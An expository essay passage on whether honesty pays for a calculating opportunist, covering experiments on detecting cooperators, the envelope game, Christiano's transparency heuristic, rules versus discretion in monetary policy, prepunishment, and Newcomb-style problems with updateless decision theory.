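Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested the idea by having people talk in groups of three for 30 minutes before playing a prisoner's dilemma. People could promise to cooperate but were free to break their promises. The players predicted each other's choices better than chance. Manson and colleagues list several later experiments with similar results. In one, by Brosig, predictions were still better than chance after she excluded those about people who had openly said they would cheat. In another, by DeSteno and colleagues, strangers who talked face to face predicted each other's choices better than strangers who chatted online.

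Manson and colleagues tested whether people could do this without discussing the game. They put 105 students into groups of three same-sex strangers and recorded them talking for ten minutes before telling them they would play a prisoner's dilemma. For each of their two partners, students chose whether to keep $3 or give it to that partner, and the experimenters doubled any gift. The payoffs were therefore the $0, $3, $6 and $9 used above. The students then guessed what the others had done and earned $1 for each correct guess. Other students watched the recordings and guessed too.

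| Who guessed | Guesses | Correct guesses expected by chance | Correct guesses made |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner on the receiving end | 206 | 108.1 | 109 |
| The third person in the conversation | 206 | 116.5 | 112 |
| Viewers who did not know about the game | 409 | 210.4 | 228 |
| Viewers who knew about the game | 411 | 206.6 | 213 |

Only the viewers who did not know about the game came close to clearly beating chance. Their success came entirely from guesses about people of the opposite sex, a pattern the researchers had not predicted and found only afterwards. Four gestures that DeSteno's team had linked to selfish play, including crossed arms and leaning back, predicted nothing here.

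The students did have stable tendencies that others could have detected, since over 90% of them treated both partners alike. But they seem to have based their guesses largely on their own behaviour, since 87% of their guesses about how a partner had treated them matched how they had treated that partner. After allowing for this, they expected more cooperation from partners who scored higher on a test of callous and manipulative traits. Manson and colleagues think such people may come across as charming.

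These results fall far short of Gauthier's condition. About 66% of the choices were cooperative, so r is about 0.66 and the ratio must exceed 2.5. The totals imply that the students took roughly 58% of cooperators and 57% of cheats for cooperators, a ratio of about 1.02. For the viewers who did not know about the game, the ratio was about 1.2.

Some people may still be able to read character. The students talked for only ten minutes, without knowing that anything was at stake. They also guessed after making their own choices, so they may have adjusted their guesses to justify those choices. Manson and colleagues object that letting people make promises, as Frank's team did, turns the task into detecting lies. That may be an advantage for Gauthier's purposes, because he is interested in people who agree to cooperate but may not mean it. The two experiments suggest that an insincere promise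 is easier to recognise than a dishonest stranger who has promised nothing.

Even that may be too pessimistic. In their review *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness*, Rossetti, Hilbe and Hauser (2022) cite a study by Sparks and colleagues in which people predicted cooperation accurately after a short meeting, even though they had not discussed the game. The review concludes that people are fairly accurate when they judge from past behaviour or from the situation. They are much less accurate when they judge from personal traits. For example, they expect more cooperation from women and attractive people, but neither trait reliably predicts it. They also trust people who refuse to calculate, and are often right to do so.

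Past behaviour helps predict what ordinary people will do, because their conduct is fairly consistent. In the laboratory, people who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others, and donors to charity are often more cooperative too. A perfect opportunist, however, would give to charity whenever the reputation was worth more than the donation, and would cheat only where nobody could find out. Such a person can therefore most easily control the kind of evidence that people read best. To recognise a perfect opportunist, others would have to rely on less deliberate signs, such as a moment's hesitation or a lack of visible guilt.

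### How much readability is enough

Gauthier's condition is demanding partly because his opportunist gains so much by deceiving a cooperative partner, getting 1 instead of 2/3. Most employees gain far more from having the job than they could safely steal in it.

Suppose a job is worth $5,000 a year more to a clerk than the next best one, and an opportunist could make another $400 a year from safe thefts. If the employer accepts every honest applicant, honesty pays as long as the employer turns away more than 7.4% of opportunists, because an opportunist who gets in 92.6% of the time expects

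0.926 × $5,400 = $5,000

If the employer also mistakenly turns away 20% of honest applicants, honesty is the better policy once the employer rejects more than about 26% of opportunists. In general, the employer must accept honest applicants at least 1.08 times as often as opportunists. The students in Manson's experiment, with a ratio of 1.02, would fall just short of this. The viewers who did not know about the game would reach it, if their ratio of 1.2 was not due to chance.

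For honesty to pay, employers must be much better at telling honest applicants from opportunists as the value of the safe thefts rises. If the clerk could safely steal $5,000 a year, the employer would have to accept honest applicants twice as often as opportunists. A slight ability to tell them apart can therefore be enough in a job where the safe thefts are small, but is far too little for someone who controls a company's bank account. Employers who know this will check such people more carefully, but the check itself is then part of the deterrent, and any opportunist would already take it into account.

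People may also overestimate how easily others can read their intentions. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) explains cooperation in experiments by supposing that players think others might detect an intention to cheat. Suppose a partner in the $9 game will cooperate unless they notice such an intention. A person who plans to cheat then gets $9 if the intention stays hidden and $3 if it shows, while a person who cooperates is sure of $6. Cheating therefore pays less on average if the intention shows more than half the time. Someone who wrongly believes it shows that often will be honest for no good reason, whereas a person who never miscalculates would know how often it really shows.

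### Choosing as if everyone would know

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, proposes a way to take this into account without estimating how easily others can read him. When he considers an act, he pretends that choosing it makes everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it, and he then picks the act whose consequences he likes best. If he is tempted to break a promise, he considers the harm that would follow if the other person had known all along that he would break it. If he is tempted to pass on a secret, he counts never having heard it as a loss, because his friend would not have confided in him knowing he would tell.

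The imagined effect runs backwards in time, and Christiano knows that nothing works like that. He argues in its defence that other people's expectations of him come from dealing with him or with people like him, from his reputation, from reasoning about what he would do, and from reading his character. He thinks nearly all these sources give him some reason to be trustworthy. Since their total influence on people's expectations must add up to 100%, he concludes that pretending to be fully visible leads to roughly the right decisions. He rejects causal decision theory, so he also counts the ways his choice is linked to those expectations without causing them.

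The sources may add up to 100% without his choice having that much influence. Part of what people expect of a stranger comes from the stranger's looks or sex, and no decision about stealing will change that part. Suppose the employer accepts every honest clerk and 90% of opportunists. Being an opportunist then lowers a clerk's chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points, but Christiano's test counts it as losing the job entirely. Both calculations rule out thefts worth $400 a year. For thefts worth between about $560 and $5,000 a year, the test still favours honesty, although she would do better as an opportunist.

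So the test is a good approximation when trust is worth much more than cheating, and too strict otherwise. Christiano accepts some of this strictness because he cares about the people around him and thinks a simple standard saves the effort of working out exactly when he could get away with less.

His test also allows exceptions. He would lie if someone asked about a secret and refusing to answer would give it away. He would also break his word if the benefit were large enough. In effect, he judges each case as an opportunist does, but counts being untrustworthy as much worse. A person could take a neighbour's ladder to rescue a child from a fire and still pass the test, because they would be happy for everyone to know.

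Christiano has another argument for being honest when detection is unlikely. Suppose Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of noticing that Bob has treated her badly. If she wants to deter him equally in both cases, her reaction at 5% must be ten times as strong. She also notices fewer cases at 5%, so each one should influence her opinion more. Christiano also thinks people are especially suspicious of someone who cheats when they probably won't get caught. If Alice's reaction grows in proportion as her chance of noticing falls, Bob loses as much on average from a safer theft as from a risky one.

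But deterring the usual $100 theft at a 0.01% risk would take a penalty of $1 million. Few people have that much to lose, and Christiano concedes that harsher reactions may also be worse for Alice. In the earlier example of repeated dealings, a cheat lost only 19 by being permanently excluded, while deterring someone who gained 2 by cheating at a 2% risk would have taken a loss of 100. Once people have responded as harshly as they can, a lower risk does make cheating more attractive.

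The argument about evidence is sound if Alice wants to know how often Bob cheats. If she detects 5% of his cheating, each case she notices implies about twenty in total, compared with two if she detects 50%. But if she would stop dealing with him after a single betrayal, the extra information would not change her decision. It makes sense to be suspicious of people who cheat when it is safe, because they have shown the disposition an employer fears. Christiano offers no data on how much harsher people are in such cases.

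He admits that none of this covers the extreme case, in which nobody will ever learn of the act and nobody knows anything about the person committing it. He thinks real situations are rarely like this, because every channel would have to fail at once. A traveller passing through a foreign city may come fairly close.

### Good actors and weak victims

A knave may answer that the best disposition is to be an opportunist who looks honest. Gauthier concedes that pretence is sometimes the best policy, but says that nobody has shown it always is. Others may be too good at detecting the pretence, or the strain of keeping it up may be too great.

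In the $9 version of his own model, with half the population constrained and recognition rates of 80% and 20%, constrained people average $3.90 and ordinary opportunists $3.60. An opportunist who looked exactly like a constrained person would win trust 80% of the time and average $5.40. The strain of pretending would have to outweigh $1.50 a meeting before real constraint became the better choice. Keeping up an act for years with colleagues and family might well be that much of a strain for most people, but someone with natural charm and no guilt to hide might feel none.

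Someone who estimates every risk correctly may still blush, and may know exactly how much blushing harms them. It can be better for that person to be honest. Someone who can also hide their disposition perfectly has no such reason to be honest, because others would respond to them in the same way whatever their disposition was.

One of Friedman's readers raises a different objection, that the most profitable disposition may be to exploit the weak, deal fairly with equals and give way to the strong. Equals might recognise this disposition and still be willing to trade with someone who has it, since it doesn't threaten them.

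But equals rarely stay equal throughout a deal. A merchant who pays in advance or an employer who hands over the keys to the shop is temporarily at the other person's mercy. If they can see that someone exploits people who cannot hit back, they have good reason to worry that they will be exploited too. The objection is stronger if the weak are a separate group, such as foreign labourers with no legal protection, because equals can then learn little from that group's mistreatment about how they will be treated themselves. Gauthier's argument gives little protection to people who have nothing to offer and no way to refuse, and he did not expect all of traditional morality to pass his test.

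Friedman accepts that a cruel disposition can also be an advantage. A bully loses more than he gains from each beating, but if others can see that he will beat up anyone who refuses a demand, they may give in without a fight. Friedman expects both dispositions to persist in the population, in proportions that depend on how people deal with one another. People can avoid a recognisable bully only if they are free to choose whom they deal with, so he expects people to be nicer in societies where most dealings are voluntary.

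## Trust in people who do not calculate

A person can lose other people's trust by being seen to work out whether cheating would benefit them, even if they then decide against it. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of asking colleagues to proofread a paper. A colleague who agrees at once makes a good impression, but people are suspicious of one who first asks how many pages it has. The biologist Robert Trivers similarly argued in 1971 that people should distrust someone who makes up for a misdeed out of calculation, because that person may cheat the next time they expect to gain from it.

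An opportunist can copy everything an honest person does, but has to examine each case before deciding. Other people may react to this examination as well as to what the opportunist does.

### The envelope game

Hoffman and colleagues model this with the envelope game, which two people play repeatedly. Suppose a courier takes a shop's cash to the bank in a sealed bag. Each round has four steps.

1. Chance determines how much the courier could gain by stealing. This temptation is low with probability p and high with probability 1 − p, and the bag hides which it is.
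2. The courier chooses whether to open the bag and look.
3. She delivers the bag or keeps the money. If she hasn't looked, her choice can't depend on the amount.
4. The shopkeeper sees whether she looked and whether she delivered. He then either ends the relationship or stays, in which case there is another round with probability w.

Delivering the bag earns the courier a. Stealing earns her more, either c (low) or C (high). If she delivers every bag and the shopkeeper stays, she can expect a total of a / (1 − w).

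Suppose the shopkeeper leaves as soon as she looks or steals. Once she has looked, she has no future with him to protect, so she may as well steal whatever she finds. Her real alternative to honesty is therefore a single theft of an average bag, and she does best to deliver every bag unopened if

a / (1 − w) ≥ p × c + (1 − p) × C

Now suppose he doesn't mind her looking and leaves only after a theft. She then knows what is in each bag when she decides, so she delivers them all only if the relationship is worth at least as much as the fullest one:

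a / (1 − w) ≥ C

Let a be 1 and w be 0.8, and let the temptation be 2 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2. The relationship is then worth 5, which is more than the average temptation of 4 but less than the largest temptation of 12, so she will be honest only if she does not look in the bag.

| The courier's policy | Expected total if he leaves when she looks or steals | Expected total if he leaves only when she steals |
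|---|---|---|
| Never look, always deliver | 5 | 5 |
| Always look, always deliver | 1 | 5 |
| Look, and steal only when the temptation is high | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Always steal | 4 | 4 |

A courier who looks into every bag but never takes anything earns only 1 from the wary shopkeeper. The opportunist in the third row does best of all with a shopkeeper who ignores whether she looks, but such a shopkeeper may not want to employ her.

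If b is what he gains from a delivery and d is his (negative) result from a theft, he is better off without an opportunist when

p × b + (1 − p) × d < 0

With p at 0.8, this means a theft must cost him more than four times what a delivery earns him. If a delivery earns him 1 and a theft costs him 6, he loses an average of 0.4 per round with the opportunist. If a theft costs him only 3, he gains an average of 0.2 per round and may as well keep her.

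Looking therefore matters only when large temptations are rare but do a lot of harm, and when the relationship is neither too short nor too long. In the example, the courier delivers unopened bags once w reaches 0.75. If w is above about 0.92, she delivers them even after looking, so the shopkeeper has no reason to care whether she looks.

Hoffman and colleagues argue that if there is even a small chance of a courier looking in the bag, her employer does better by paying attention to whether she looked. He may have reason to dismiss her even if she then delivered the bag and did him no harm, because she may open a fuller one next week.

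Mutual distrust is also an equilibrium, in which the courier always steals and the shopkeeper always leaves. As with the folk theorems, the model shows that trust is possible but not that people will reach it. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations that began with random mixes of policies and let the more successful policies spread. Some populations settled on cooperation without looking and others on distrust. Cooperation without looking was stable only if enough partners left those who looked. With the courier's numbers, at least 68% of shopkeepers would have to leave a courier who looked.

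As in the earlier models of repeated dealings, the courier is honest only because honesty is to their advantage. A perfect opportunist would work this out from the average contents of the bags and then choose not to look inside any of them, even though looking is free.

But the shopkeeper can rely on her honesty only while she doesn't know what is in the bag. If a bag tore open and she saw 12 inside, she would take it, since delivering it would be worth only 5. A courier who would never steal would be safer to employ.

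### A single dealing

The same effect can occur between people who deal with each other only once. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) describes a game in which the partner decides after seeing whether the other person looks but before that person acts. Suppose a shop owner needs someone to mind the shop for a weekend. An applicant can ask how much will be in the safe before the owner decides whether to hire her. If he doesn't hire her, both get nothing.

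In this version, when the temptation is low, she gains less by stealing than by being honest. Say she gets 3 if she is honest, 1 if she steals when the temptation is low, and 8 if she steals when it is high. The owner gains 2 if she is honest and loses 18 if she steals when the temptation is high. The outcome depends on how often the temptation is low.

| Chance that the temptation is low | Result |
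|---|---|
| 90% or more | She asks, he hires her anyway, and she steals only if the temptation is high |
| From 71% to just under 90% | She does not ask, he hires her, and she is honest |
| Below 71% | He does not hire her |

At 80%, for example, an applicant who asks would lose the owner an average of 2, so he turns her away. An applicant who doesn't ask would gain an average of 2.4 by stealing, less than the 3 she gets for honesty, so he can trust her even without later dealings to keep her honest.

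One time in five, she passes up 8 and takes 3. Hilbe and colleagues point out that someone who saw only this last step would think she was an altruist. They also find that people are more likely to avoid looking when giving in to the largest temptations would harm the partner most.

The model depends on her having no chance to look once he has hired her. If she could open the safe after he left for the weekend, she would look and take the 8 if it was there. A repeated relationship gives the partner more protection, because he can leave if he later notices her looking.

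### Rules against even considering it

Some rules forbid thinking about an act as well as doing it. Hoffman and colleagues mention research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock on "sacred values", such as life, love and honour, which people refuse to trade for money. Observers judge a person harshly for considering such a trade, even if the person refuses it, and more harshly the longer the decision takes. The envelope game offers an explanation. A parent who would need time to think about an offer for their child might accept a high enough one.

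The same reasoning could explain why suggesting a prenuptial agreement can damage a relationship, or why voters distrust politicians who consult pollsters before taking a position. People object when politicians calculate their own interests, such as the chance of re-election, but want them to think carefully about how many people a war would kill.

Hoffman and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown that taboos occur mainly where temptations are large, rare and harmful to others. They also think that people gain trust by upholding a taboo while the rest of society is left worse off. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) reaches a related result with a model of how observers judge contributions to a group when some people may have a good excuse for not contributing. The model works the same way even if the contributions benefit nobody. When loyalty is in doubt, observers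 may demand sacrifices as proof of it, even from people who claim a legitimate excuse. So a reputation for keeping a rule strictly can benefit a person even if the rule is useless.

### Do observers reward people who do not check?

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, ran two experiments on cooperating without calculating the cost. In one, people could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long people spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted people who cooperated without calculating more than those who calculated first, and the people who didn't calculate were in fact more trustworthy.

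Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one result from this paper with 1,826 people, compared with 735 in the original, and did not find the effect. They retested one result from each of 26 papers, and 12 of the 26 results did not replicate. They warn that one result failing to replicate does not necessarily mean that the paper's other results would fail too.

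Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, recruited 1,306 pairs of people in Britain for each of five experiments. In the first, the experimenters told participants that one player had entrusted 10p to another, that this had been tripled, and that the recipient had kept all 30p. Both players were fictional. One member of each pair had 10p and could spend some of it to give the victim 15p. This person knew that helping would cost between nothing and 10p, and could check the exact cost before deciding, which was always 5p.

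The other member of the pair, the observer, then chose how much of another 10p to entrust to this person. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the recipient decided what share to return. In half the pairs, the observer could take into account whether the recipient had checked the price. A second experiment was the same except that people could pay to take 15p away from the cheat instead of helping the victim.

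People checked less when observers could see them do it. The share who checked fell from 78% to 69% when they could help, and from 67% to 54% when they could punish. They seem to have expected more disapproval of checking than observers showed.

| | Share of the 10p that observers sent | Share that the recipient returned |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who did not check | 63.4% | 48.7% |
| Helpers who checked | 60.6% | 43.5% |
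| Punishers who did not check | 48.8% | 46.1% |
| Punishers who checked | 51.5% | 43.8% |

Helpers who did not check returned clearly more, so not checking was a sign of trustworthiness. Whether observers rewarded it is less certain. They sent slightly more to helpers who did not check, but the difference was not statistically significant, although a Bayesian analysis favoured a real effect. Among participants who had understood the instructions best, the gap was wider and statistically significant, with 68.3% sent to helpers who did not check and 62.7% to those who did. In the whole sample, helpers who did not check received less than 1p extra, even after the experimenters had tripled the amount sent.

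For punishers, neither difference was statistically significant, and observers sent slightly more to those who had checked. People can punish out of spite as well as fairness, so a readiness to punish at any price may not be reassuring. Among people who chose not to punish, those who hadn't checked the price were more trustworthy than those who had. Some of those who hadn't checked may have been unwilling to hurt anyone, even for free.

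Engeler and Raihani also ran experiments in which people knew the price but could check how much their act would help or harm the other player. They expected observers to approve of punishers who checked the harm, much as voters want politicians to consider the casualties of a war. Observers sent these punishers slightly more, 48.5% against 45.5%, but by the usual test this difference could also be due to chance.

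Observers had little reason to avoid helpers who checked, because each penny sent to one returned 1.31p on average, compared with 1.46p from a helper who did not check. In the envelope game, by contrast, the partner leaves because he would lose by dealing with someone who looks. The experiments show that checking is a sign of character, but they don't test the situation in which the game predicts that checking will end a relationship.

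In Gambetta and Przepiorka's *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (2014), participants chose between a generous and a mean way to split money with another person. Some knew that their choice might later affect whether others trusted them, while the rest did not. Observers trusted generous participants more when those participants had not known this, and when observers could be sure the generosity had happened. Mean participants who could lie about their choice did so, and then betrayed those who trusted them.

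### Habit as a rival explanation

People might also cooperate without calculating because it saves effort. According to the *social heuristics hypothesis*, which David Rand and others developed, cooperating usually benefits people in daily life because they meet again, so they make a habit of it and keep to it even in anonymous experiments where it doesn't benefit them. If so, observers don't necessarily learn anything about people from seeing them cooperate without calculating.

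Hoffman and colleagues accept that habit may play a part, but argue that it does not explain why people would trust intuitive cooperators more than reflective ones. They cite an experiment by Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro in which readers thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet immediately than of someone who hesitated first. Engeler and Raihani's participants also checked the price less often when someone was watching, which a habit that only saves effort does not explain.

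The best-known evidence for the habit explanation came from an experiment that Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published in 2012. People in anonymous groups of four contributed more to a common project when they had to decide within 10 seconds than when they had to wait at least that long. Later attempts to repeat this gave mixed results, so Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 new replications that all followed a plan published in advance.

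The original analysis left out everyone who broke the time limit. Analysed the same way, the new data also showed higher contributions under time pressure, by 10.4 percentage points compared with 15.3 in the original. But leaving people out can create such a difference. If slow deciders are also less generous, removing them from the group under time pressure raises that group's average contribution, even if the pressure changed nobody's decision. In the original data, the difference was only 8.6 points when everyone was included. Bouwmeester and colleagues analysed their own data both ways and concluded that the results were consistent with this kind of selection and with no causal effect of time pressure.

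Rand replied in *Reflections on the Time Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report* that the wider evidence still supports the idea that deliberation makes people less cooperative with strangers they will not meet again. He accepted that the replications showed the limits of testing this idea with time pressure. Hurrying people may not make them rely on habit, so the failure to replicate is stronger evidence against this experiment than against the hypothesis. It is not much evidence against the envelope game, which concerns what observers infer from watching someone decide.

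Someone who never miscalculated would not need a habit that only saves effort. But if the shopkeeper was watching, that person would still have a reason not to look into the bag.

### Calculations that nobody sees

All of this works only if others can tell whether someone looked before cooperating. Robert Frank's account of honest emotions has to explain why someone who is sincere today could not cheat tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues need only assume that people cannot look secretly. They think this is realistic in at least some settings, because people who gather information ask questions and take longer to answer, and deliberation can also raise the heart rate and widen the pupils.

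These signs are of little use against someone who calculates in private. A clerk who remembers the staff rota knows which nights the manager is away without risking suspicion by asking. In this model, the courier loses nothing by looking if the shopkeeper never notices, so she can steal only from the full bags and expect 8.9 instead of 5.

He does not have to notice every time. If he notices each look with probability s, and she steals only when the temptation is high, she can expect

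3.2 / (1 − 0.64 × (1 − s))

This falls below 5 once s is above about 44%. At 20% it is still 6.6, so a shopkeeper who only occasionally notices would not deter her.

Some people have the opposite problem, because they can't help knowing. An experienced courier might tell from the weight of a bag how much is in it. If the shopkeeper realises this, he will trust her only if the relationship is worth more to her than the fullest bag or if he believes she would never steal. Otherwise, she loses a job that a less perceptive courier could get. The shopkeeper could solve the problem by never putting more than 5 in a bag, because then it would not matter whether she knew what was inside.

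## Choosing a policy when others predict the choice

The shopkeeper with the sealed bags reacts to what he sees the courier do. People can also react to what they predict someone will do, before that person has acted. Even someone who never miscalculates can then lose by choosing the best act each time. Economists worked out one of the clearest examples, in which a government takes the place of the thief and its citizens take the place of the shopkeeper.

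### A government that decides each year

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by choosing whatever policy is best at the time than by committing to a rule. According to the Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on their award, the problem affects many decisions, including how to set tax rates. For example, once people have built factories, a government can tax those factories heavily without discouraging anyone from building them. But if people foresee the tax, they build fewer.

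*Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) studies inflation. Each year, people form an expectation of how much prices will rise, and the government then chooses how much they actually rise. Inflation is harmful, and each extra point does more harm than the last. But inflation above what people expected can reduce unemployment, and it shrinks the real value of government debt. The US public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

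Let π be actual inflation and πᵉ expected inflation. With simple numbers in place of the model's two parameters, the government's loss for the year is

½π² − 2(π − πᵉ)

The government wants to minimize this loss, and πᵉ is already fixed when it chooses π. A small increase in inflation adds π times the increase to the loss through the first term and subtracts twice the increase through the second. The government therefore gains by raising inflation until π reaches 2, whatever people expected.

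Citizens can work this out too, so they expect inflation of 2. The government surprises nobody, and its loss is ½ × 2² = 2. If a binding rule kept inflation at zero and people knew it, the loss would be 0. If people trusted the rule and the government managed to break it once by setting inflation at 2, the loss would be ½ × 2² − 2 × 2 = −2, which is lower still.

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss | Counterpart among thieves and honest people |
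|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | A thief whom nobody suspects |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | An honest person whom others trust |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | A thief whom everyone expects to steal |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | An honest person whom everyone takes for a thief |

In the last row, the government is in the position of Glaucon's just man with a reputation for injustice. Whatever people expect, choosing 2 instead of 0 lowers the loss by 2. A government that decides each year will therefore always choose 2 and end up with a loss of 2 when it could have had 0. Being expected to inflate raises its loss by 4, and inflating lowers it by only 2.

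The argument that an opportunist can copy any rule fails here because expected inflation, πᵉ, depends on the government's policy. A government that chooses afresh each year can set inflation to zero, as the rule requires, but it cannot make people expect zero the way being bound by the rule would.

The government in this model makes no mistakes and does not suffer from weakness of will. Its preferences never change either, unlike those of the woman who keeps putting off saving for retirement. It even wants the same things as a typical citizen. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that Kydland and Prescott's problem arises even in a society of identical households. Barro, in *Rules versus Discretion*, points out that the average surprise is zero with or without an enforced rule, so all the government gives up by accepting the rule is some useless inflation.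 (The model leaves out private information about the economy, which was the reason for allowing a central bank some discretion below a cap.)

The rule works only if something enforces it, since the government would gain 2 by breaking it in any year when people trusted the government. Barro and Gordon ask whether the fear of losing that trust could be enough. They suppose that after a broken promise, people expect inflation of 2 for one year and then trust the government again. A government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 2 this year and loses 2 next year. If it cares even slightly less about next year than this year, it will break the promise, and people who know this will not believe the promise.

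They can believe a less ambitious one, because there is less to gain by breaking it. If next year counts 90% as much as this year, the lowest inflation the government can credibly promise is

2 × (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9) = about 0.11

If next year counts half as much as this year, the figure is about 0.67. If next year counts 90% as much but people stay distrustful for two years instead of one, a promise of zero is credible, because breaking it would bring a loss of 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42. A patient government can therefore get most of the benefit of a binding rule without having one, for the same reason that Hobbes's Foole should keep his agreements when he has many future dealings.

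### The vault on Friday

In *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, the philosopher Preston Greene describes a case in which later dealings play no part. A company called MegaTech lets its employees collect their own pay from a vault on Fridays, and nobody checks the vault afterwards. On Monday the company predicts which employees would take too much, and fires them. One fired employee protests that he was not planning to steal, because he would never risk the punishment. His boss replies that he would have changed his mind on Friday, once he was alone in the vault and realised he could safely take more.

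Suppose that the job is worth $50,000, that a clerk could steal $5,000, and that a clerk whom the company fires gets nothing. Let a be the probability that the forecast is right, and suppose it is the same for honest people and thieves. A clerk who would never steal can expect

50,000 × a

and one who would steal on Friday can expect

55,000 × (1 − a)

The honest clerk does better when a is above 55/105, or about 52.4%.

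| Accuracy of the forecast | Never steals | Would steal on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $25,000 | $27,500 |
| 60% | $30,000 | $22,000 |
| 80% | $40,000 | $11,000 |
| 99% | $49,500 | $550 |

A forecast barely better than a coin toss is enough because the job is worth ten times as much as the theft. If the clerk could steal $50,000, the company would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time, and if the clerk could steal $1 million, more than 95% of the time.

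A clerk who still has her job and is standing in the vault will have $55,000 if she takes the extra money and $50,000 if she doesn't. The company did all its firing on Monday, so nothing she does now can get her fired. She therefore gains by stealing however accurate the forecasts are, even at 99%. Greene observes that even a weak system of punishment after the fact would do more to deter her on Friday than the forecasts do. If the company would fire her on discovering the theft, a camera with an 11% chance of catching her would be enough to make stealing a mistake.

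The relevant chance of punishment therefore depends on whether someone is choosing a policy or an act. Suppose that forecasts catch 80% of would-be thieves on Monday and cameras catch 10% of those who get through. A person who is willing to steal faces an 82% chance of punishment overall, but only 10% when deciding in the vault on Friday. If the forecasts caught 10% and the cameras 80%, the overall chance would still be 82%, but the chance in the vault would be 80%. Someone choosing a policy should use the 82% in both cases, while someone choosing an act should use 10% in the first case and 80% in the second.

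Greene concludes that a company relying on forecasts alone would fire its grudging employees along with the habitual thieves. Grudging employees comply because they fear punishment, while willing ones would leave the money alone even if they could safely take it. Ordinary punishment keeps both groups honest. With forecasts alone, grudging employees would have nothing left to fear on Friday, so they would steal, and the forecasters can see that they would. The company's threat therefore sorts employees by character without giving anyone in the vault a reason to be honest. The perfect opportunist is one of the grudging employees and does worse as the forecasts improve.

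A grudging employee who hears about the policy in time can improve her prospects by coming to care about honesty or by committing herself in advance. For example, she might ask the company to send a colleague into the vault with her every Friday. With forecasts that are 80% accurate, this would raise her expected income from $11,000 to $40,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $29,000 for the arrangement. She has to make it before the forecast, because on Tuesday it would gain her nothing and prevent her from taking the $5,000.

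Greene illustrates why timing matters with a man who would murder his ex-wife if he had a gun and could get away with it. If the police forecast murders before he decides whether to buy the gun, the threat of prison gives him no reason to refrain, since he cannot change a forecast they have already made. If they forecast only after people have bought guns, he can stay out of prison by not buying one. Greene therefore suggests that a legal system that punishes people in advance should at least wait until they have taken a substantial step towards the crime. Punishing only people who already intend to commit the crime would not help. Greene compares this variant to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle.

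### A lift out of the desert and two transparent boxes

Decision theorists usually discuss the same structure with two other examples. In one, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is stranded in a desert. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a driver offers to save the hitchhiker's life in return for $1,000 from a cash machine in the city. The driver cannot enforce payment, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the hitchhiker is lying about being willing to pay. Being left behind is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1 million.

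A hitchhiker who would pay expects to lose about $11,000, nearly all of it from the small risk that the driver misjudges them, while one who would not pay expects to lose $990,000. But once either hitchhiker is in the city, paying costs $1,000 and brings no benefit, just like leaving the money in the vault.

The second example is a version of *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. Someone stands in front of two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains either $1 million or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the second. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the second box if she expected the person to see it and still leave the $1,000 behind. The million corresponds to the job in the vault example, and the $1,000 corresponds to the theft.

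Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, although the two problems have the same structure. They suggest that people answer differently because the stories differ in vividness, or because it feels wrong to cheat someone who has saved one's life. That feeling may be a good, but separate, moral reason to pay. One can remove it by supposing that the driver is a machine that wants the hitchhiker to burn the money.

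### Choosing the act and choosing the map

A causal decision theorist judges each act by what it would cause from now on. If the second box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1 million, so the theorist takes both. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker shouldn't pay and the clerk should steal.

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that a person would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. In Nozick's original problem, the second box is opaque, and choosing it alone is a sign that it contains the million, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. But if the boxes are transparent, the choice gives no further evidence about their contents, and the evidential decision theorist takes both as well.

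*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, selects a policy before taking observations into account. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes this method and treats a policy as a map from observations to acts.

1. List the things you might observe.
2. List the possible maps, each of which assigns an act to every observation.
3. For each map, work out what would happen if it were yours, including how predictors would respond to it. Use the probabilities you had before you observed anything.
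4. Choose the map with the best expected result.
5. See what you actually observe, and do what the map says.

With the transparent boxes, a person sees either a full box or an empty one and can take one box or both in each case, so there are four possible policies.

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
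| Take both | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

The first map is best, so a person who sees the million leaves the $1,000. A causal decision theorist follows the third map and usually finds an empty box.

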